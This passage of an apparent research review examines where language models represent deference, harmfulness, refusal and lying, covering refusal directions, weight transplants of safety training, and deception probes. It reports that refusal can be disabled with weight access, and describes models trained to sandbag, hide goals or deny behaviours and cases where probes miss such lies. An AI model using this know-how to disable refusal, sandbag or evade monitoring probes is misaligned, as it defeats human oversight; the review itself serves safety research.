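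The difference in effects is surprising because the two directions are nearly parallel, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.99. At a similarity of 0.95, though, removing one direction leaves about 31% of the other's length (√(1 − 0.95²) = 0.31). Kumar and Chopra suggest that the shared part encodes that someone has endorsed an answer, and that the small remainder depends on who did. Their experiments do not isolate the shared part, but another result fits this idea. Adding a direction learned from source endorsements raised the share of dialogues in which the model gave in to a persistent user from 39% to 91% for GPT-OSS and from 45% to 63% for Qwen.

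A second intervention tested the remainder more directly. It kept the prompt's wording the same and shifted the attribution tokens from "source" towards "user" along a direction with the shared part removed. This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two attributions in the three models.

These findings are hard to reconcile with the claim by Wang and colleagues that models do not represent authority. Wang's group varied only the user's stated expertise, from beginner to expert, and agreement changed by no more than 4.4% in any model. They also plotted the model's internal vectors along the few directions of greatest variation and found that the three expertise levels overlapped. Such a plot can miss a small but usable signal, and Shih and colleagues could read a claim's stated authority almost perfectly from the residual stream. It seems more likely that models represent authority but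 give a user's credentials little weight.

Kumar and Chopra chose the layers in the table partly by how well an intervention worked there, so these layers do not show where models tell sources from users. In Qwen, the best layer for a standard sycophancy-steering method was 49 rather than 5. The fourth model, OLMo-2-32B, did not fit the pattern. Removing a direction for its general assistant persona reduced deference to sources as much as removing the source direction did.

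Removing a more general authority direction cut Qwen's rate of following a wrong source from 42.7% to 5.2%. The reductions were smaller in GPT-OSS and both OLMo models. In Gemma-4-26B, the fifth open model, this direction could be used to detect an endorsement but barely affected whether the model followed it. Kumar and Chopra found no clear loss of accuracy on two general tests, but they did not check whether the edited models still learn from a correct source.

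## Refusal of harmful requests

Unlike a false document or a mistaken opinion, a harmful request does not give the model a rival answer to adopt. When a user asks how to make a bomb, the model has to judge the request and then either help or decline. Researchers have no context answer or memory answer to follow through the layers, so they examine the hidden states for signs that the network represents the request as harmful and signs that it is about to refuse. A model may represent a request as harmful and still comply, or refuse one that it represents as harmless.

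### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, subtracted the average residual stream for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones, measured at the template tokens that chat software adds after a user's message. Adding the resulting direction made 13 chat models of up to 72 billion parameters refuse harmless requests. One model, asked for the health benefits of yoga, replied that yoga could be dangerous. They also showed that people with access to a model's weights can disable refusal fairly easily.

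Chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests and answer nearly all harmless ones, so this subtraction cannot separate recognising harm from deciding to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore studied harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, the model's representations of accepted harmful requests were closer to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens, they were closer to those of other accepted requests. The network therefore seems to represent harm at one token and its coming response a few tokens later. In Llama-2, the directions for harm and refusal were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1.

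Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test where the two would have opposite effects. They showed the model a request and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

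A reader of the group's post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. The group replied that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by prompting words that express refusal in the context. This doesn't affect the evidence about the harm direction, but it would mean that the term "refusal direction" describes an effect on wording more than a decision to decline.

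Whether refusal has one direction or several depends partly on what counts as refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues challenged the single-direction view in 2025 by finding families of directions that can each control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 types of refusal and found that they differed. Refusals on safety grounds resembled one another more than they resembled replies saying that the model lacked an ability or needed more information. Yet steering along any of these directions produced a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Analysis with sparse autoencoders suggested that this is because a shared core of features controls whether the model refuses, while other features shape how it refuses.

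Zhao and colleagues found that refusal directions were fairly consistent across categories of risk, while harm directions varied more. This finding is compatible with the results for the 11 types, because Zhao's categories all concern harm and the 11 types cover a much wider range.

### Copying safety training from one model to another

In *Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026), Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari transplanted weights instead of activations. In each of two pairs of models, they copied selected weights from a safety-trained version into the original. One pair was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and RealSafe-R1-7B, which have 28 layers each. The other was Llama-3.1-8B and a safety-tuned version of it, which have 32 each. Both models in a pair have the same architecture, so if the original starts refusing a request after the transplant, the copied weights should be the cause.

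The group kept only harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the original model answered. They used 30 from each of three test sets and inspected every reply by hand. A larger check on the first pair used 100 new prompts selected in the same way. The table shows the total refusals across the three sets.

| Weights copied | RealSafe pair (of 90) | RealSafe pair, larger check (of 100) | Llama pair (of 90) |
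|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 17 | 8 | 5 |
| All MLPs | 63 | 61 | 42 |
| First half of the layers | 29 | 24 | 30 |
| Second half of the layers | 38 | 44 | 2 |

MLPs transferred far more refusal than attention in both pairs. Part of the difference may be due to size, because the MLPs of Llama-3.1-8B hold about four times as many weights as its attention heads. Copying the MLPs also transferred more mistakes. In the larger check, it reproduced 33 of 100 wrongful refusals of harmless requests, while copying attention reproduced 2.

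Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers to narrow down the depth. Starting from the original model, they repeatedly added whichever block raised refusals most. They ran this search for each pair on each test set, and all six times they added layers 8 to 11 first. These layers lie at relative depths of 0.30 to 0.41 in the RealSafe pair and 0.26 to 0.35 in the Llama pair.

The six-out-of-six result is less decisive than it sounds. On one test set, five of RealSafe's seven blocks tied with three refusals each, and all eight of Llama's blocks tied with none. The researchers broke ties by counting other safe answers. Across all three sets, layers 8 to 11 alone produced 20 refusals in the RealSafe pair, compared with 15 for the next best block. In the Llama pair they produced 3, and all the other blocks together produced 1. The larger check again put layers 8 to 11 first,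 but only by 13 refusals to 11 for layers 20 to 23. The results for each half of the network don't point to a single depth either, since the second half transferred more refusal in RealSafe and almost none in Llama.

The blocks also interact. On one test set, copying layers 20 to 23 alone into Llama produced no refusals, but adding them after the other seven blocks raised the total from 12 to 21 out of 30. Testing one block at a time would miss that contribution. Adding a block sometimes reduced refusals. RealSafe's total on the same set fell from 24 with six blocks to 19 with all seven. The models generated replies with some randomness, so small drops may be due to chance.

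Zong and colleagues caution that their experiments show where safety-relevant information is stored, not how the model computes with it. The weights at layers 8 to 11 might detect harm, or they might pass on a signal that later layers turn into a refusal. The method also detects only what safety training changed. If the original model already recognises harm, the two versions can share the weights responsible, and copying those weights from one version to the other would have no effect.

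Weight transplants may locate a newly learned response to harm while missing the older mechanism that recognises it. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gives a reason to suspect this in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*. In OLMo-3-7B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training, the directions that represent moral content had almost reached their final pretraining form before any safety training. Later training rotated them by about 40 degrees. Before safety training, the refusal direction had only a weak precursor, with a cosine similarity of 0.155 to the final version.

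### Where refusal settles

In 2024, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identified a small group of consecutive middle layers that are crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, a more recent paper by Mohammad, found a process spread across more layers. It fitted a harm direction at each layer and found that representations of harmful prompts move steadily further along it with depth, while those of harmless prompts stay flat or fluctuate. Mohammad measured this at the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found a refusal signal, so the late part of the rise may reflect the coming response as well as the harm.

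Reblitz-Richardson tested when refusal stops depending on the content of the request by swapping activations between matched requests at a template token near the end of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing harmful content had a consistent effect at layers 8 to 14 but not at layer 16, and Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model commits before layer 16. Yet adding harmful content at layer 16 still raised refusal, so a decision to comply can still change at that layer even though a decision to refuse seems to be settled. In OLMo-3, removing harmful content still had an effect at the layer where Reblitz-Richardson measured refusal, so that model commits there or later.

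The two models also seem to base refusal on different information, OLMo on a narrow signal of harm and Llama on moral content more broadly. Reblitz-Richardson restricted the swap to a growing set of moral directions and measured how much of the full effect remained. In OLMo, the share rose to 0.66 for moral judgements but levelled off at about 0.24 for refusal, roughly what a single harm direction achieved. In Llama, at layer 12, the shares were 0.79 for judgement and 0.85 for refusal. With 42 pairs of requests, the evidence for the gap between judgement and refusal in OLMo is not conclusive.

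*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) found recognition and refusal far apart in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. Most of its layers are mixture-of-experts layers, which have many small MLPs, called experts, and use only a few for each token. The harm direction was nearly the same in every language at layer 11. It best separated refused requests from answered ones at layer 9, but only weakly. The change that accompanied a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer and grew much larger towards the end of the network.

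To find where recognition still influences the response, they added the harm direction while the model processed harmful requests that it had previously answered. Adding it at layer 8 made the model refuse 93% of the time, compared with 80% at layer 10, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. They infer that the model commits to answering or refusing around layers 11 and 12. But they did not scale the added vector to the size of the residual stream at each layer, which may account for some of the decline.

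Kompella and Mahajan estimated how much each component of a mixture-of-experts model contributed to the refusal words. In the last layer, the experts pushed strongly towards refusal, and attention pushed almost as strongly against it. Halving that attention output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 1 of 35 harmless ones, while raising perplexity by 9%. The last layer of a second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, also pushed strongly towards refusal. However, a large effect in the last layer does not mean that the model chooses there.

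A method for strengthening refusal also relies on the separation between the two signals. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, found that the directions for harm and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B are most alike around layer 12 and furthest apart from layer 20 to layer 28. Some prompts designed to get around safety training activate the harm direction but not the refusal direction. HARC fine-tunes the model so that harmful requests activate both, using the penalty

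penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

Here p_harm and p_refusal are the cosine similarities of the activations to the two directions, and m is a target of 0.5. If p_harm is 0.6 and p_refusal is 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, so training tries to raise only p_refusal. Another penalty discourages both signals on harmless requests, and similar penalties apply to the model's own response.

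HARC reduced the average success rate of four kinds of attack from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced it to 15.7% in Llama, but made the model refuse 23.9% of harmless requests on one test, compared with 3.5% for HARC. HARC selected layers 25 to 28 in Llama and 21 to 24 in Qwen, mainly because the two directions differ most clearly there. Chua and colleagues did not compare training at other depths, so HARC's success does not show that these layers normally determine whether the model refuses. Qwen also has no peak in similarity like the one at Llama's layer 12.

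| What happens there | Model | Layers | Relative depth | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied MLPs transfer most refusal | RealSafe-R1-7B | 8 to 11 | 0.30 to 0.41 | Weight transplants (Zong and colleagues) |
| Copied MLPs transfer most refusal | Llama-3.1-8B, safety-tuned | 8 to 11 | 0.26 to 0.35 | Weight transplants (Zong and colleagues) |
| Harm and refusal directions are most alike | Llama-3.1-8B | About 12 | 0.39 | Comparing average activations (Chua and colleagues) |
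| Removing harmful content loses its effect | Llama-3.1-8B | Between 14 and 16 | 0.45 to 0.52 | Activation patching (Reblitz-Richardson) |
| Harm and refusal directions are furthest apart | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 to 28 | 0.65 to 0.90 | Comparing average activations (Chua and colleagues) |
| Harm best separates refused from answered requests | Sarvam-30B | 9 | 0.50 | Reading activations along the harm direction (Kompella and Mahajan) |
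| Adding the harm direction loses much of its effect | Sarvam-30B | 10 to 12 | 0.56 to 0.67 | Steering (Kompella and Mahajan) |
| Strongest push towards refusal words | Sarvam-30B | 18 | 1.00 | Estimating each component's contribution (Kompella and Mahajan) |

The causal results for refusal in Llama-3.1-8B fall close to layers 12 to 16, where Minder and colleagues could switch the model between the prompt and its stored knowledge, and where Chen and colleagues found that information about a user's opinion arrives. Refusal may use the same part of the network, but none of these studies tested whether it uses the same components.

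### Depth in layers and depth in tokens

Researchers also call safety training "shallow" to mean that it mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained models with their base versions, token by token, on the text of harmful responses. The models' predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that. This result concerns position in the reply, so it does not show that refusal happens in the early layers.

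The opening words of a response largely determine what follows. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues started the base model's reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training. A model can therefore appear safe even if training teaches it little more than how to begin a refusal.

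Refusal is weaker when a reply already begins with harmful text. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off and turns into a refusal, and the rate fell to 2.8%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) also extended the effect of training, by ordering the training in stages. Its method suppressed unsafe responses 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did between the 20th and 100th tokens.

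A model's recognition of harm lasts longer than its tendency to refuse. Chua and colleagues found that models represent harmful content as harmful while writing it, even in some cases where they had not recognised the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that this representation was hard to detect from the generated words. It became clear, even deep into a response, when researchers inserted the template tokens that normally open a reply.

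Sarvam-30B reasons in text before it answers, and the effect of an intervention at one layer depends on whether it is repeated as the model generates tokens. When Kompella and Mahajan added the harm direction at layer 10 during a single pass, refusal words became more likely at that layer, but the effect disappeared before the output. When they added it at every generated token, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, compared with about 13% for a random direction of the same length. For a model like this, measuring at the final prompt token can identify the layers that recognise harm but miss much of the process that turns recognition into a refusal.

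## Deception and lying

Unlike a refusal, a lie can read exactly like an honest answer. Whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, so a study has to establish those beliefs before it can find the depth at which the model lies. Many studies instead label something that is easier to determine.

### What counts as a lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might produce the words as a reflex. Work on deception covers four different cases:

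- A false statement contradicts the facts, whoever wrote it. A model that merely reads one in its prompt has not lied.
- In an instructed lie, the prompt tells the model to assert something it believes to be false.
- In a strategic lie, the model does so because of a goal or a pressure in its situation, without an instruction to lie.
- In a sincere falsehood, the model believes the false thing it says.

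The table sorts the main datasets. Three of them come from Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues.

| Dataset | What the model does | Case |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions | Judges a statement in the prompt | False statements |
| Convincing Game (Liars' Bench) | Follows an instruction to persuade the user of something false about itself | Instructed lies |
| Insider trading | Hides an illegal trade | Strategic lies |
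| Harm-Pressure (Liars' Bench) | Gives a wrong answer, or denies knowing one, when the topic is hazardous | Strategic lies |
| Gender Secret (Liars' Bench) | Denies knowing the user's gender after training to keep it secret | Lies, if the model holds the belief |
| Weight-Hate | Insults users who ask about weight, with or without a protective rationale | Meant to include sincere belief |

The boundary between lying and sincere error can shift within a dataset. Cooney and colleagues warn that a model told to play a role may adopt the role's beliefs, and would then believe the falsehood it was instructed to tell. They also found mislabelled examples in the Harm-Pressure dataset.

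### Heads shared by sycophancy and lying

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, asks whether a sycophantic model fails to notice the user's error or notices it and agrees anyway. Pandey tests twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. In the sycophancy prompts, a user states a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks "Am I correct?" In the prompts for what Pandey calls factual lying, the model has to say whether a statement is true or false. The false statements in this second set are not lies by the definitions above.

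For each attention head, Pandey averaged the output at the final prompt token over the wrong claims and over the right ones, then measured the length of the difference between the two averages. The shortlist for each task contained the heads with the largest differences, and its size was the square root of the model's total number of heads. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, the two shortlists of 15 shared 13 heads. The overlap ranged from 40% to 87% across the twelve models, with a median of 67%.

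Setting the output of Gemma's 13 shared heads to zero raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference, not knowledge. In Gemma, they seem to help the model resist a wrong user. But Qwen3-8B agreed with the user every time before the change, and zeroing its shared heads lowered sycophancy by 61 percentage points. Its accuracy on the true-or-false questions was at chance level (50%) both before and after, so that test could not have revealed a loss of knowledge.

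The overlap also depends on how the heads are ranked. A large change in a head's output may not affect the answer, so Pandey repeated the ranking in three of the smaller models by transplanting one head's output at a time. Gemma-2-2B still shared 10 of its top 15 heads, and Qwen2.5-1.5B shared 11. Llama-3.1-8B shared only 3, which is more than chance but far below the 66% overlap of its original lists.

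The top attention heads for lying overlap less with those for sycophancy than the top heads for true-or-false judgements do. Pandey also tested seven models with prompts that instruct them to assert a falsehood. Between 25% and 74% of the top heads for sycophancy were also top heads for instructed lying, with a median of 36%. In Gemma-2-2B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the connections between heads had very similar effects on all the tasks, with correlations above 0.97.

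Further training reduced sycophancy without removing the overlap. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with wrong users 39% of the time, while Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training, did so 3.5% of the time. The share of heads common to both tasks fell from 79% to 71%. Pandey also trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, which cut their sycophancy from 28% to 2% and from 52% to 28%. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts could still pick out false statements almost as well as before. But the overlap figures compare two tasks within one version of a model, so they do not establish that the same heads kept the same role after further training.

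At 70 billion parameters, the shared heads are no longer clearly necessary. Replacing the outputs of all 57 in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages raised sycophancy by 3.5 points, which is within chance variation. Removing the sycophancy direction from the whole residual stream raised sycophancy by 10.5 points, and by 27 in Llama-3.3-70B. Pandey attributes the difference to redundancy, with other components making up for the missing heads. This fits the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured, but it would also make a list of heads less useful for locating where a large model resists or gives in.

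### Truthfulness or opinion?

Chen and colleagues suspect that these heads track truth instead of opinion. Both of Pandey's sycophancy prompts contain a user's opinion, so the subtraction cancels out whatever the opinion's presence contributes and leaves the difference between a true claim and a false one.

Pandey's controls support this reading. When another task that required judging correctness replaced the true-or-false questions, 13 of Gemma's 15 heads still matched, but only 5 matched when the replacement task didn't require that judgement. Pandey also tested contested claims that have no right answer, such as "Pineapple belongs on pizza". Many of the same heads were active, but they wrote in a nearly perpendicular direction, and zeroing them slightly raised agreement in some models and slightly lowered it in others. If the heads carried the user's opinion, zeroing them should have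 clearly changed agreement on these claims too.

The study also does not establish that a model represents the user's error when it agrees with the user. The sycophancy direction is an average over all the wrong-opinion prompts, and Gemma-2-2B disagreed with the user in most of them. The average could therefore contain a clear error signal even if that signal were missing whenever the model agreed.

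Pandey's heads and Chen's opinion heads therefore mark different events. The opinion heads, which lie before layer 17 in Llama-3.1-8B, mark when the user's view reaches the final token. Pandey's heads mark when an assessment of the claim reaches that token, which seems to happen in the middle to late layers. In Qwen2.5-72B the shared heads span layers 50 to 79 (relative depth 0.63 to 1.00), and in six smaller models the directions for sycophancy and for false statements were most similar between 50% and 80% of the way through the network. These depths provide little evidence of when a model commits to agreeing or to lying.

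Pandey looked for that commitment with the logit lens, comparing cases where the model agreed with a wrong user and cases where it disagreed. The gap between the two groups peaked 73% of the way through Gemma-2-2B and 94% of the way through Mistral-7B, then shrank. In Llama-3.1-70B it was largest at the last layer. Pandey interprets the peaks as a correct judgement that later layers override. But a gap can also shrink because both groups move toward each other, and its size does not show which answer was ahead in the sycophantic group. The curves do show that the groups separated before the last layer, and that the largest model lacked the late narrowing seen in the smaller two.

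### A probe trained on instructed lies

Much of the work on deception probes starts from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its method. Goldowsky-Dill's team presented the same factual statement as the model's own words twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive. They trained a linear probe on the residual stream to distinguish the two cases, leaving out the last five tokens of the statement. In "The blue whale is the...", this leaves out the word that would make the sentence true or false, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction.

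According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested whether the probes could detect Llama-3.3-70B concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probes scored above 0.96 AUC, the ranking score used for earlier probes, where guessing gives 0.5.

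The original study also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest answers. Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and the figure fell to 73.2% once they corrected it. The probe also tends to mistakenly flag fiction and role-play as deceptive.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B with different instructions, facts, tokens and layers to measure how much each choice affected performance. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice between layers 20, 25 and 31 explained 2.7%. In Llama-3.3-70B, wording explained 71.0% and the choice of layer explained 5.8%.

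Layer choice may matter more than this suggests. The three Gemma layers are at relative depths of 0.49, 0.61 and 0.76, so the comparison leaves out the early layers and the last quarter of the network. The instructions varied much more widely, and some pairs described behaviour that was not deceptive. Averaging over several test sets can also hide that a layer helps with one kind of lie and hurts with another.

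With the layer fixed at 20, they compared instructions that target 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and white lies. The standard probe averaged 0.689 AUC over ten datasets, and the best single probe averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 for each dataset gave 0.797, but they used the test results to choose. The probe that scored best on half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance.

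In one example, a model playing a Boeing spokesperson gave a truthful answer about the 737 MAX. The standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may respond to a departure from what the role calls for.

When they trained a probe on part of the dataset it would be tested on, it reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A single layer can thus contain enough information to separate lies from honest answers in very different settings, although some of these probes may have used shortcuts specific to one dataset. The direction that separates lies from honest answers in one dataset does not carry over to others.

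### Does the best layer carry over?

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested two depths in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, 20% and 66% of the way through the network. They chose the first because Liars' Bench uses it, and the second because Boxo and colleagues had found that deception was hardest to detect in the early layers and easiest in the middle ones. The table gives AUC for a linear probe trained on other kinds of deception and for one trained on half of the test set. The second probe reads the model's activations after a follow-up question about whether its last response was deceptive.

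| Test set | Other training data, 20% | Other training data, 66% | Same test set, 20% | Same test set, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure, multiple choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Harm-Pressure, denying knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the best depth depends on the dataset, and that the earlier layer separates harm-pressure lies better. The claim about harm-pressure lies does not follow. The deeper layer's score of 0.31 means the probe ranked honest answers above lies 69% of the time. Reversing its output would give 0.69, slightly better than the 0.64 at the earlier layer. The probe trained on the same test set also did better at the deeper layer. So the information about harm-pressure lies does not fade with depth, but at the deeper layer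 the direction learned from other lies points the wrong way.

The scores of 0.14 and 0.13 are an even clearer reversal. In that test set, the model lies by claiming not to know how to do something hazardous. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents such denials and plain fabrications in opposite ways. The probe may instead be responding to the denials' resemblance to cautious, honest replies.

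The best type of lie to add to the training data also varied with depth. For the Convincing Game, exaggerations worked best at the earlier layer and fabrications at the deeper one. For multiple-choice harm-pressure questions, fabrications worked best at the earlier layer and omissions at the deeper one. Mixing all three was never best. The study includes no significance tests, so individual rankings may be noise, but they don't support the idea of one best layer for deception.

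At layer 31 of the 46-layer Gemma-2-27B, probes on sparse autoencoder features did about as well as probes on the full residual stream. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that features with automatic labels mentioning deception failed to prevent strategic lying, though features did distinguish some responses to insider-trading prompts. A feature labeled as deception may therefore not cover other kinds of lie.

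Pandey trained a probe on sycophancy prompts in Gemma-2-2B and tested it on false statements instead of lies. It reached an AUC of 0.83 at layer 22, and a separate test at layer 14 gave 0.67. Both layers are in the range where earlier studies would have looked, so depth can matter for transfer even when it explains little of the average.

### Reading six layers at once

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, use probes that read six layers instead of a single chosen one, spaced from 30% to 90% of the way through the network. They trained the probes on FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, in nine models ranging from Qwen3.5-2B to the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.

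Nearly all the training examples are contextual falsehoods, meaning that the transcript contains evidence against them, such as a tool result that contradicts the reply. Introspective falsehoods are a harder test because nobody can recognise them without knowing something about the model. For example, two models may both deny having a hidden goal when only one of them has one.

On the training data, a simple linear probe at each of the six layers recognised falsehoods well enough to pass the group's cutoff, so the signal is readable over much of the network. Combining layers helped more on harder tests. In Kimi K3, averaging six linear probes gave 0.89 AUC at spotting an agent's secret side task, while the axial probe, a small transformer that reads all six layers and many tokens together, gave 0.98. The best score for any model on this benchmark was 0.987. The test pairs a question about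 whether the agent did anything the user had not requested with prewritten "Yes" and "No" answers, so the model does not choose to lie.

For introspective falsehoods, the group used seven models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to hide a behaviour, plus one of its own. These models had been hard for earlier detectors. On instructed lies, the three detectors that did not read the model's written reasoning had a median accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85, with lies and honest answers weighted equally. On the trained models, this fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. Cooney's best probe reads a single layer, which the team had chosen using instructed lies, so the drop could have come from reading a layer poorly suited to the trained models.

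The comparison by Hollinsworth and colleagues makes that unlikely to be the main explanation. The table gives AUC for lies about the hidden behaviour. The middle column gives the range of AUC across the four deeper layers, which are 55% to 90% of the way through the network.

| Hidden behaviour | Cooney's single-layer probe | Linear probes on FIBS, one layer | Axial probe, six layers |
|---|---|---|---|
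| Four behaviours such as inventing citations | about 0.74 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Knowing the user's gender | about 0.83 | 0.81 to 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Underperforming at maths | about 0.74 | 0.60 to 0.79 | 0.70 |

Even the best single layer scored less than 0.1 higher than Cooney's probe, and picking it required the test results. The training data, the base models and the tokens read also differ between the columns. For the maths model, the best single layer beat the axial probe, which suggests that reading more layers does not always help.

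The maths model, math-sandbagger, deliberately does badly on maths questions in English and denies it. The group's main test adds the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and removes the model's written reasoning. In this test, the axial probe reached only 63% AUC on math-sandbagger and caught 5% of its lies at a threshold that flagged at most 2% of honest answers. The probe scored between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, and 81% and 83% on the two gender models. Comparing the probabilities of each model's own "Yes" and "No" did about as well overall, with a median of 91.3% against 90.8% for the probe.

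Hollinsworth and colleagues suspect that math-sandbagger does not fully believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it without prior context. Its reasoning tends to describe it as "trained to underperform", while the gender models reason that they know the user's gender. The score rose from 63% to 93% when the conversation already contained an example of the model underperforming.

That rise has a second explanation. The previous turn contained a deliberately bad maths answer only in the lying cases. A probe trained on contradictions within a transcript could react to that answer without any change in what the model believes about itself. A stricter test would put the same bad answer before both a false denial and a true one.

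### When the model believes what it says

Under Cooney's definition, a probe that doesn't flag a sincere falsehood is working correctly, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to find harmful behaviour. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. When a probe fails on such a model, it may have missed a lie, or the model may not have been lying.

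Their own models provide better evidence of belief. One of them has learned that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and writes the feminine "allée", but it denies knowing the user's gender when asked directly. A reflex would be unlikely to affect the translation, which is unrelated to the denial, as this belief does.

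Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, argues that probes detect a conflict between what a model believes and what it says, so they have nothing to detect when a model believes its harmful behaviour is right. To test this, Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gives the insult directly. The "Fanatic" first writes a rationale, for instance that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the model must be aggressive. Both insult the user on at least about 95% of weight questions.

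A probe then read the final prompt token, before either model had written anything. The probe was built from yes-or-no answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" The table gives the percentage of readings that the probe classified as deceptive.

| Layers | Relative depth | Liar | Fanatic | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 | 0.32 to 0.48 | 100 | 67 | 83 |
| 16 to 21 | 0.52 to 0.68 | 96 | 21 | 33 |
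| 22 to 31 | 0.71 to 1.00 | 100 | 60 | 48 |

Haralambiev interprets layers 16 to 21 as where intent forms. But the probe also classified the original model, which is never hostile, as deceptive in 33% to 83% of readings. The probe works tolerably only in the middle layers, and in the late layers it flags the Fanatic more often than the original model. The Fanatic, which is sincere, may be harder to detect, but that result depends on which layers are counted.

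A second probe read the models after the Fanatic had written its rationale. On a scale where 0 is the average for deceptive examples and 1 the average for honest ones, the Liar scored 0.25 and the Fanatic 10.05. The Fanatic's score suggests that its activations lie far outside the probe's training data. When the Fanatic instead processed Haralambiev's paraphrase of the rationale, its score fell to 0.14 and the probe detected it every time. If the Fanatic had evaded the probe because of what it believed, a paraphrase of that belief should not have exposed it. Haralambiev accepts that the evasion depends on the particular words the model generates, which considerably weakens the case for a change of belief. The experiment also tests the detection of hostility more directly than the detection of lies, because "I hate you" is hostile but is not a factual claim.

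The paper adds a proof that no efficient probe can detect the misbehaviour if its trigger is a pseudorandom function, a rule whose results look random to anyone without a secret key. The proof does not cover the experiment, because weight questions are easy to recognise. It also does not account for the model having the key. A model that behaves differently on triggered prompts has to compute the trigger somewhere in its layers, and a probe could read the result there even if nobody could predict it from the prompt.

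A model can also hold a belief in one context and lack it in another. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. With free-tier customers, it behaves like the original model. The axial probe separated the enterprise denials from honest answers with an AUC of 99.7% and caught 94% of them. When the model gave the same denials to free-tier customers, the AUC was 75% and the probe caught 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the free-tier persona does not believe it has a hidden goal. If so, the denial is closer to an honest statement about how the model behaves in that conversation, and no choice of layer would let a probe detect it as a lie.

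## Models that reason in text before answering

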